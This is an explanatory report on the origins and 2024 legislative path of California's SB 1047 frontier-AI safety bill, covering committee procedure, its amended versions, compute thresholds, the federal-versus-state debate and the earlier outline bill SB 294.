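# Origins and 2024 legislative path of California's SB 1047

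## How a California bill becomes law, and what SB 1047 was

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut their models down, and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The Legislature amended it ten times between March and August, and both houses passed it in the last week of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

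The bill that reached Newsom differed a good deal from the one Wiener introduced. Most of the changes came at fixed points in the Legislature's procedure, where committees and outside groups can bargain over a bill's wording.

### Author and sponsor

The California Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. Only a member can introduce a bill, and that member is called its author, even if someone else had the idea. A sponsor is an outside person or group that brings a legislator the idea or a draft and then works to get the bill passed. The word causes confusion because in Congress, as *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) points out, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. Even when a California sponsor supplies finished language, the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own lawyers, drafts the bill.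 The author's staff find supporters, handle opponents and deal with the committees.

SB 1047 had outside sponsors, which is common. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of introduced bills and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills also did better than otherwise similar bills, though part of the difference may come from sponsors' skill in picking bills that would have passed anyway. Critics complain that legislators do not understand the bills they carry and that sponsors make the decisions. Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, thinks these critics misunderstand the process.

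### From introduction to the Senate floor

A senator's bill starts in the Senate, where a clerk reads out its number, author and title. This counts as the first of three readings, and the bill then goes to the printer. Under Article IV of the state constitution (Counsel Stack, *California Constitution*), neither house may act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the members vote to waive the delay. For SB 1047, that day was 9 March.

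The Senate Rules Committee chooses the policy committees that will hear the bill. Policy committees judge a bill's substance rather than its cost. According to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, a bill that crosses subjects may get a double referral, meaning that two policy committees must hear and approve it. SB 1047 had a double referral in each house. It went to Judiciary and Governmental Organization in the Senate, and later to Privacy and Consumer Protection and Judiciary in the Assembly. At a hearing, the author presents the bill and witnesses speak for and against it. The bill moves on only if a majority of the committee's whole membership votes for it, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

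Committee staff publish an analysis before each hearing. It explains how the bill would change existing law, and it usually names the sponsor and the organisations in support and opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 followed the usual layout, describing existing law first and then giving a numbered account of "this bill". The existing law it listed included the general rule that people must answer for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, which bears directly on a bill about developers' liability. An analysis can cover amendments before they are published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, covers the bill "as proposed to be amended", and the amended text came out two days later.

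An author who wants to change a bill before a hearing can submit author's amendments. The chair of the committee that holds the bill signs them, and the house adopts them without a hearing. Committee amendments are those the committee adopts by roll-call vote at a hearing. Some are hostile, meaning that the author opposes them, while the author has accepted others in exchange for the committee's votes. The Legislature's history of a bill records hostile and accepted amendments alike as "do pass as amended", so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn who wanted a change.

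Bills that would cost the state money must also go through the Appropriations Committee in each house. According to Micheli's (2024) *Frequently Asked Questions on California's Suspense Files*, a bill that Legislative Counsel marks as "fiscal" goes to Appropriations unless its cost is small or it is on the list of uncontroversial items. Appropriations hearings are supposed to concern money. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025-26, the session after SB 1047's, witnesses are to address a bill's fiscal impact, and policy comes up only if a committee member raises it.

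At this stage, an Appropriations committee places costly bills on its suspense file, a list of bills it decides together at one hearing. The Senate committee's rules for 2025-26 set the thresholds at $50,000 in any year from the General Fund, the state's main account, or $150,000 from special funds. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules* set a single threshold of $150,000 from any source. These thresholds are low enough that a bill creating a new state office, or much new work for an existing one, will normally exceed them.

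Twice a year, each committee goes through its suspense file and announces the results for hundreds of bills in quick succession. The Assembly committee takes no testimony at this hearing. Some bills go to the floor, often with amendments, and the rest are dead for the year. Chairs typically give no public reason for either result, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that follows the state budget. The leaders of each house appoint the committees, so they can use the suspense file to quietly stop a bill or insist on changes, for reasons that may have little to do with cost. SB 1047 went onto the file in both houses.

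On the floor, the bill has its second reading, when the house takes up the committee's amendments, and then its third, with debate and a roll-call vote. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. These are majorities of the full membership, so being absent or not voting has the same effect as voting no. The final wording must also have been in print and online for 72 hours before the vote.

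### The Assembly, concurrence and the governor

A bill that passes the Senate goes through the same steps in the Assembly: the Rules Committee, policy committees, the Appropriations Committee and the floor. An Assembly member presents it there on the senator's behalf. If the Assembly amends the bill, it returns to the Senate for concurrence, a vote on whether to accept the amendments. If the Senate refuses, the bill can go to a conference committee, usually three members from each house, which tries to agree on one text for both to pass. Any senator may vote differently on concurrence than in the earlier vote, because the wording has changed.

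The California Legislature's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) gave each house until 24 May 2024 to pass its own members' bills. Policy committees had to act on bills by 3 July, when a month's recess began, and Appropriations committees by 16 August. Members could amend bills on the floor until 23 August and pass them until 31 August. The last deadline comes from the state constitution, which bars both houses from passing ordinary bills from 1 September of an even-numbered year. Because 2024 was the second year of a two-year session, a bill that missed that deadline would have had to start over in the next session. From late April onwards, SB 1047 met each deadline on its path with one to three days to spare, and several of its amended versions date from those same days.

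The clerks then prepare the enrolled bill, a proofread and certified copy for the governor. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto bills that passed by the end of August. Under the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law without a signature.

The Legislature can override a veto if two thirds of each house's members vote to do so, which takes 27 senators and 54 Assembly members (California State Senate, *Glossary Of Terms*). CalMatters (2024) reported that legislators last overrode a governor in 1979, although 170 of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses with more than two thirds of the votes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributed this to party loyalty and to legislators' concern that a governor they override is likely to veto more of their bills. Thad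 Kousser, of the University of California, San Diego, suggested that members are sometimes glad to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it themselves. If Kousser is right, a bill can pass by a large majority even when fewer members want it to become law.

### The twelve printed versions

Every round of amendments produces a new printed version, which legislative staff identify by its date. When a committee amends a bill, the new text usually appears one to six days after the vote. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the Legislature's record of the bill, lists the twelve versions below, and its dated history shows how each one arose.

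| | Date in 2024 | Version | How the text arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February | Introduced | Wiener's original text |
| 2 | 20 March | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments, before the Judiciary hearing |
| 3 | 8 April | Amended in Senate | Judiciary Committee amendments |
| 4 | 16 April | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments, before the Governmental Organization hearing |
| 5 | 30 April | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments, before the Appropriations hearing |
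| 6 | 16 May | Amended in Senate | Appropriations Committee amendments |
| 7 | 5 June | Amended in Assembly | Author's amendments, before the Privacy and Consumer Protection hearing |
| 8 | 20 June | Amended in Assembly | Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amendments |
| 9 | 3 July | Amended in Assembly | Judiciary Committee amendments |
| 10 | 19 August | Amended in Assembly | Appropriations Committee amendments |
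| 11 | 22 August | Amended in Assembly | Floor amendments |
| 12 | 3 September | Enrolled | Final text for the governor |

### The AI terms in the bill

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2024 that meant the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because a leading model may be ordinary two years later, a legal duty needs a firmer test. SB 1047 therefore placed its duties on the developers of a "covered model", which it defined mainly by the size of the training run. The definition changed between versions of the bill.

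The behaviour of such a model depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. To train a language model, developers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across much of the written material they can collect.

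All of that is arithmetic. One step of it, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, often means operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. The enrolled text uses both quantities. Its threshold for a covered model was more than 10²⁶ total operations and a cost above $100 million, while its definition of a computing cluster required a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the compute threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak and would take longer.

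Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and it can weaken a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. The drafters therefore had to decide whether the company that built the model or the person who altered it was responsible for a fine-tuned copy. The enrolled text uses a separate term, "covered model derivative", for unmodified copies and many altered ones.

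That question is most pressing when a developer releases a model's weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for misuse and cut people off. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model. Researchers and small companies can study and adapt a model they could never afford to train, but the developer can no longer recall the copies. This is why it matters that the "full shutdown" in the enrolled text applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

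Training compute is not harmful in itself, but it is useful in a safety law mainly because a developer knows the figure early. SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, when a company knows how much compute it is about to buy but has no model to test. In the years before 2024, models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also keeps students, university laboratories and small firms outside the law without a list of exemptions.

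Compute remains a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to outside tools can add abilities with very little extra compute. Newsom's veto message centered on a related objection, that a small model in a high-risk setting may be more dangerous than a large one doing routine work. The enrolled text addressed only the problem of outdated thresholds. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figures by regulation, while the $100 million floor would have remained, adjusted for inflation.

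## Why the proposal was made in California

Throughout 2024, critics of SB 1047 told Wiener that preventing mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure was a job for Congress. He answered that most of the leading AI companies were in California and that Congress was not going to act. Few people disputed where the companies were, but the two sides disagreed about whether Congress might still act and whether one state could do much good alone.

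### Where the companies were

In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the September 2023 press release for SB 294, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that California was home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Newsom had used the same figure earlier that month in the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023). Neither text gives a source or explains who ranked the companies, so the exact number is not very reliable. But major AI companies were concentrated in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters in San Francisco, which Wiener represented, and Google and Meta were nearby to the south.

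Lawmakers expected other governments to copy what California did. Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened the hearing on 2 April 2024 by saying that California's rules would become the rules for the United States "and maybe even beyond". He admitted that this sounded like hubris, according to the CalMatters transcript.

The bill's legal reach depended less on where a company was located than on whether it served Californians. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that companies would leave the state if the bill passed. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill would also cover companies elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. On that reading, a developer that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up its customers in California.

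### Congress and the net neutrality precedent

At the April hearing, Wiener asked those who wanted to wait for Congress how many laws it had passed on social media and data privacy. California had passed a consumer privacy act in 2018, and by March 2024 the state's privacy agency was drafting rules on automated decisions. Wiener said society had been wrong to let social media spread before anyone had assessed the risks, and that repeating the mistake with AI would have far worse consequences.

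Wiener's favourite example was SB 822, the net neutrality law he carried in 2018. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or favouring those that pay. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, repealed the national rules in 2017, and SB 822 restored them within California. Lobbyists had told Wiener then, too, to leave the issue to Congress. He promised to "pack up shop and go home" if Congress ever replaced SB 822 with a good federal law. Six years later, he told the committee, Congress still had not acted.

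SB 822 had also survived legal challenges. The Trump administration and the internet providers' trade associations sued soon after Governor Jerry Brown signed it, according to Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law* (2022). The Justice Department dropped its case in February 2021. The trade associations lost three times in federal court and gave up in May 2022.

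The appeals court's reasoning makes SB 822 a narrower precedent than Wiener's story suggests. According to Engadget's *Federal appeals court upholds California net neutrality law*, the judges held that the FCC could not preempt, or override, the state's law because the agency had given up its power to regulate internet service as it once had. The ruling therefore helps a state when a federal agency has given up its authority and Congress has not acted. It does not protect state laws from an act of Congress, and Wiener never claimed that it did.

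### Resolutions, an executive order and two open letters

By 2023 the California Legislature had already acknowledged in a resolution that AI might be catastrophically dangerous. The resolution, ACR 215, was adopted in August 2018 and endorsed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers had drawn up the principles in January 2017 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, led by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Principle 21, in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), holds that AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves.

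Assembly member Kevin Kiley carried the resolution, with more than 60 co-authors in the Assembly, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Kiley presented it partly as a way to make California more competitive. The resolution was not binding, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). In August 2023 the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a nearly identical resolution, according to Plural Policy's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). Wiener could cite these votes, but unanimous support for a nonbinding resolution is weak evidence of support for a law with penalties.

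Other AI measures followed the same pattern. A 2019 resolution urged the President and Congress to adopt a comprehensive AI policy. Another, in August 2023, backed the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on safety, discrimination and privacy. Bills with legal force mostly did worse. A proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence died on the Senate's suspense file, and a 2023 bill against discrimination by automated decision tools died in an appropriations committee. One bill that passed required an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies used. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* (2023) described the governor and lawmakers as having been wary so far of regulating a technology they might not fully understand and of hindering businesses important to the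 state's economy.

Newsom signed an executive order on generative AI on 6 September 2023. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside," he said in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2023). The order put duties only on state agencies, which had to report on the technology's uses and risks, write guidelines for buying it, train state workers, and analyse by March 2024 how it might threaten the state's energy infrastructure, including in ways that could lead to mass casualties. In the preamble, Newsom named bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the risks that called for "measured guardrails" and promised to work with the Legislature. He also noted that research institutions struggled to get enough computing power, a problem that CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 294 and SB 1047, was meant to ease.

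Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 built on Governor Newsom's order. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, welcomed the order in *Governor Orders California Agencies to Study AI Uses, Risks*, then fought the bill. The obvious difference is that Newsom had asked nothing of private companies.

Public warnings that year were blunter than anything in the order. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, released a one-sentence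 statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both texts in their analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). They also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

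These warnings made it hard to dismiss the bill's concerns as fringe, since the heads of companies it would regulate had voiced them. They are much weaker evidence about who should do the regulating, because neither letter included a call for a state law. The organisations behind the letters were also not neutral about SB 1047, since the Future of Life Institute supported it at the hearing and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy affiliate was one of its sponsors.

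### The case for leaving it to Washington

About two weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued for federal rules instead in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. Other states often follow California, so ITIF feared that the bill would lead to fragmented state rules and drive developers to other states or abroad. It wanted national standards that would preempt the states' own. It also thought Wiener was wrong that federal action was unlikely. The Commerce Department had already set up an AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was collecting advice on safety standards.

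A coalition of industry associations led by CalChamber made much the same case to the Judiciary Committee, warning of a "patchwork" of inconsistent rules. The day after the hearing, CalChamber repeated that the federal government was already handling the issue appropriately. It added that, by hampering Californian companies, the bill could leave the state more exposed to dangerous models from places beyond its control. OpenAI made the patchwork argument in August, when it told Wiener to leave AI regulation to Congress.

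The coalition had a fair point about confusion. The spring version of the bill required developers to follow guidance from both NIST and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and nothing guaranteed that the two would agree. ITIF's evidence of federal action was weaker because it consisted of executive branch work that rested on an order a later president could withdraw. Wiener told the committee that the order's future was in doubt, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

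### Min, Niello and Wiener on 2 April

Two senators on the committee raised harder questions than the lobbyists did. One of them, Dave Min, who had a background in banking, worried that the state lacked the expertise to supervise AI. He said that federal bank regulators are better paid than state ones, and that nobody had been pleased with how California's regulators handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Supervising AI would also require scarce expertise, and the state had a budget shortfall, as Wiener knew well from chairing the Senate's budget committee. Without that expertise, companies might treat complying with California's rules as a formality. Min suggested narrowing the bill to what the state could do well.

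Wiener replied that the bill would not have the state supervise AI the way banking regulators supervise banks. Developers would not need a license, or official approval before training or releasing a model, although some people had wanted both requirements. They would have to test their models under clear rules, and the Attorney General could sue those who did not. This answers part of Min's objection, because suing after a violation takes fewer specialists than approving models one at a time. However, someone at the state would still have to read the companies' safety filings and judge whether their testing had been good enough.

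Min also suspected that industry might come to like a weak California law. Companies that found it easy to comply with or work around could tell Washington that the largest AI state already had strong rules and that the matter belonged to the states. Wiener pointed out that Congress could legally "occupy the field" at any moment, meaning it could pass its own regulation and preempt every state's. But Min's concern was whether a state law would make Congress less likely to use that power, and Wiener answered this only by citing Congress's record of doing nothing anyway. Min conceded that the record was a good argument, and voted for the bill because AI would have advanced a great deal by the following year.

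Roger Niello doubted that the law could work at all. He said that when California had acted on other subjects without waiting for Congress, its controls could be effective within the state. But the harms from AI would cross borders, he argued, and California could not prevent them if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. The comparison with SB 822 is also weakest on this point. Californians benefited from net neutrality whether or not Nevada had it, but a California safety rule does nothing about a dangerous model that someone trains in another country and never offers in the state.

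Wiener largely agreed that a state law was second best. Ideally, Wiener said, Congress would act and then sign a treaty with China and the other big countries. Britain and the United States had just agreed to work together on AI safety, but Wiener argued that the rules had to become law at some point, and that California was a good place to start because so much of the development happened there. That concentration helps answer Niello's objection for as long as it lasts, since a rule covering a handful of Californian developers would reach a large part of the world's frontier models. Niello acknowledged that the bill might also guide other governments, and so did not vote against it, but did not vote for it either.

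### The dispute in 2026

Min had feared that companies would cite state law as a reason for Congress to do nothing. Since then, opponents of state regulation have mostly cited the growing number of state laws as the reason for federal preemption instead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

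President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband money. It cancelled no state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 fifteen months earlier, publicly opposed the order and defended California's right to pass its own safeguards.

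In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, so the dispute is again partly about what an agency can do without a new statute.

Congress still has not passed a federal AI safety law. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its co-sponsors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 1047 had provisions on all three. In November, Trahan, whose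 party takes control of the House in January 2027, instead proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

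## SB 294, the outline bill of September 2023

On 13 September 2023, the day before the Legislature adjourned for the year, Scott Wiener published SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, an outline that grew into SB 1047. It was an intent bill, so it stated what the Legislature meant to enact later and would have imposed no duties on companies even if it had passed.

### How Wiener came to the subject

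The New York Times traced the idea to a series of "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. The blog Astral Codex Ten quoted the passage after the veto. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and supported SB 1047, added that someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain the risks of AI to a state senator. She worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking hard about how to help.

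Alexander is half joking, and neither account gives a month. Both suggest that Wiener took up the issue through conversations with people already worried about it.

His office said that by September it had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia". The only group it named was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded to study how to keep advanced AI under human control. ARC was a natural choice for a bill about testing because its evaluation team had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it.

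### Why he published it so late

The bill could not have passed in 2023 because its text appeared the day before the session ended, and legislators had to wait 72 hours before voting on it. Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged that an intent bill could not move that late in the year. Wiener explained that printing a proposal as a bill was the best way to draw comments on it. He planned to spend the autumn hearing from researchers, company leaders, security experts and labor leaders, and to start moving a full bill in January. His office said an Assembly bill on single-payer healthcare was taking a similar approach.

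TIME, which interviewed Wiener the day before publication, reported that the finished law could take effect at the beginning of 2025 at the earliest.

The approach let Wiener collect objections before any committee had to vote, and nobody had to take a public position. SB 294 never had a hearing as an AI bill, so no committee analysis lists its supporters and opponents.

### The text of the bill

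The AI text was about three pages long. In the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 294*, the Legislature's lawyers summarised it as a statement of intent to set standards for developing, deploying and scaling up frontier models safely "in the California market". The standards would rely mainly on disclosure requirements. The phrase "in the California market" already pointed to Wiener's 2024 position that the rules should apply to companies with customers in California, wherever they had their headquarters.

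Werner (2023), in *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*, summarised the bill the day after its text appeared. Developers of advanced models would disclose their plans for analysing risks, building safeguards, testing their models' capabilities, releasing them responsibly, and improving these practices over time. The bill also called for liability rules and for security measures to keep advanced systems from foreign adversaries. Other passages covered limiting job losses, sharing the economic gains from AI, and CalCompute, the public research cloud.

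Wiener's press release was longer and more specific than the bill. It described a reviewing body, audits and identity checks on cloud customers, none of which Werner or TIME mentioned in their accounts of the text. Its description of the framework left out two of the bill's aims, which concerned foreign adversaries and job losses.

### The framework, part by part

The rules were to apply to models developed and trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Neither document gave a figure. Akin's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023), an October note to the law firm's clients, pointed out that Wiener had not defined "frontier" either. It offered a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed that summer, under which a frontier model must "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing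 models". A company cannot apply that test to a model it has not yet trained, a problem that a compute threshold avoids.

Wiener told TIME that he wanted to leave the threshold to his fellow lawmakers. Choosing one was going to be difficult because the largest AI systems were growing so quickly. The press release cited an analysis in which the computing power behind them had doubled about every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, which is about 11.5-fold growth per year. Had the trend continued, the largest training runs would have grown more than twentyfold between September 2023 and January 2025, the earliest date the law could take effect. A threshold set just above the largest model of 2023 would have covered many models by the time it applied. Wiener's office cited the trend to argue that new abilities could appear suddenly and that legislators should not wait.

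Under the bill, developers would have to submit plans stating which safety risks they were testing for, how they intended to improve the tests, and what they would do if they saw signs of danger. They would also have to state under what conditions they would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new capacities. The plans would have to cover both deliberate misuse and unintended consequences, and look ahead to larger models.

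The press release gave examples of possible misuse. Future language models might make it easier to cause harm with biological or chemical weapons. Some models could already write working cyberattack code, and researchers had shown that a model could write phishing messages to elected officials that appeared to come from constituents.

The approach resembles a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to added safeguards, or a pause, if its tests reveal dangerous abilities. Warning signs are easier to act on if the company has already publicly defined them. The weakness is that each developer would write its own plan, so a company could disclose a weak one and follow it faithfully.

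**Review and audits.** The reviewing body was meant to assess the plans and order further audits where needed. Wiener did not know who would do this work. "I don't think there's an agency that, tomorrow, could implement this," he told TIME. He said the state might expand an existing agency or create a new one, and he thought the decision would ultimately be Newsom's. Some coverage made this sound more settled than it was. Government Technology's headline was *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*, although the article gave both options. At the April 2024 hearing, Dave Min also expressed doubts about the state's expertise.

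The press release described liability in two ways that do not quite match. Its opening paragraph referred to "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks". Further down, it placed liability on those who "fail to take appropriate precautions" against misuse and unintended consequences, and TIME quoted the same wording from the bill. If a developer took every sensible precaution and a terrorist still used its model in a way that people had predicted, the developer might have to pay under the first wording but not under the second.

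The second is close to California's ordinary negligence rule. It would still have added to existing law, because courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a crime that a stranger commits with its product. Wiener also left open whether companies or individual employees would be liable. He told TIME that he did not want to prejudge the question, only to create "a real incentive for companies and labs to take this seriously".

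**Cloud customers.** Companies that rent out computing power would have to adopt "know your customer" policies for any service large enough to train a frontier model. The term comes from banking, where banks must verify account holders' identities to prevent money laundering. Few developers own all the hardware they train on, so a cloud company may be the only outsider able to notice an unknown customer buying enough capacity for a frontier model. These policies could help the state find developers that did not come forward. They also depended on the missing compute figure, which would determine which services were large enough to count.

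The state would build CalCompute, a cloud computing cluster within its public university system. The press release describes the cluster in one place as available to AI researchers and smaller developers, and in another as dedicated to research on safe and secure development. A startup building an ordinary product would qualify under the first description but perhaps not the second.

Accounts of where CalCompute came from also differ. Wiener's office said it built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of SB 1047, credited Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that later became one of the bill's sponsors. Both could be true if the nonprofit adapted Stanford's idea for California.

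### First reactions

The press release included three endorsements. Christiano thought that AI companies could "cut back most of the risk" and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for detecting and responding to early signs of dangerous abilities. He said California could hold the companies to account by requiring such policies, without meaningfully slowing innovation. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that regulation usually follows harm and that this was "unacceptably dangerous" with advanced AI. She expected some harms that nobody had foreseen, and thought the bill proposed "many sensible and promising preparations".

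Both came from the research community most worried about catastrophic risk, and neither faced the cost of complying with the bill. Christiano's own organisation had advised on it. Their support shows that the people whose concerns Wiener had adopted thought he had understood them.

The third and most general endorsement came from an investor, Roy Bahat, who runs the venture capital fund Bloomberg Beta. In a tweet, he welcomed the fact that the Legislature and the governor were both taking AI regulation seriously, and he hoped for more public money for research "along with appropriate limits on AI". He did not discuss testing, audits or liability.

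Neither TIME nor Werner quoted a company or trade association for or against SB 294. TIME noted that a state that is home to the AI companies might find it awkward to regulate them, and contrasted the bill with Newsom's order of the previous week, which aimed to keep California "the world's AI leader". POLITICO's analysis of SB 1047, which was introduced with a full text on 7 February 2024, reported that at least one prominent technology group, the Chamber of Progress, opposed that bill. The lack of quoted opposition to SB 294 that autumn is poor evidence that the industry accepted the plan, because a three-page outline with no numbers gave companies little to calculate costs from.

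### What happened to the number

SB 294 no longer dealt with AI by 2 July 2024, when SB 1047 was before the Assembly. That day, the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) correctly listed SB 294 as "Health care coverage: independent medical review".

An amendment to a California bill can replace its entire text with text on another subject, and the bill keeps its number, author and original date of introduction. Legislators use this practice, known as "gut and amend", when the deadline for new bills has passed or when another proposal has stalled and needs a new bill.

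Wiener replaced the contents of SB 294 twice. He introduced it in February 2023 as a housing bill on floor area ratios, according to *SB 294*, an entry on the bill list of the architects' association AIA California. A floor area ratio is a building's total floor space divided by the size of its plot, so a low maximum keeps buildings small. California already stopped local governments from setting the maximum too low for projects of three to ten homes, and Wiener wanted to extend that protection to larger projects. The bill went to two committees but had no hearing for seven months.

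On 13 September the Senate suspended its rules and Wiener replaced the housing text with the AI outline. The next day the bill moved from the Governance and Finance Committee, which had been holding the housing version, back to the Rules Committee, which assigns bills. It stayed there until 3 January 2024, when the Legislature returned and Wiener replaced the AI text with a health insurance proposal. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB294 Drafts & Versions* lists five printed versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB294* records what happened to each.

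| Date of version | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Housing: floor area ratios | No hearing |
| 13 September 2023 | AI: statement of intent | Sent to the Rules Committee, no hearing |
| 3 January 2024 | Health insurance: review of denied treatment | Senate Health Committee approved it with amendments, 9 to 2 |
| 11 January 2024 | Health insurance, revised | Senate passed it, 31 to 7, on 29 January |
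| 24 May 2024 | Health insurance, revised again | Assembly Health Committee approved it, 12 to 3; the Appropriations Committee held it on 15 August |

According to LegiScan's *CA SB238*, Wiener had carried a bill with the same title as the health proposal in 2023, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee had held it on 1 September, twelve days before the AI outline appeared. SB 294 revived the proposal. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), insurers that refused mental health or addiction treatment to patients up to the age of 26 would have had to send the case to independent reviewers without waiting for the patient to appeal. The same committee stopped the proposal again in August 2024.

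This was a change from the original plan to put the full AI text into SB 294 by January, and the likely reason is the Senate's deadlines. Because Wiener had introduced SB 294 in 2023, it had to pass the Senate by 31 January 2024, even if its contents changed. The California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024) for 1 February shows that its clerks took back 2023 bills that had missed that deadline, including another of Wiener's, SB 270. The health proposal could move quickly because the Senate had already passed a version of it. An AI bill that was still being drafted would have had four weeks for its committee hearings and floor vote, whereas SB 1047, as a new bill, had until 24 May.

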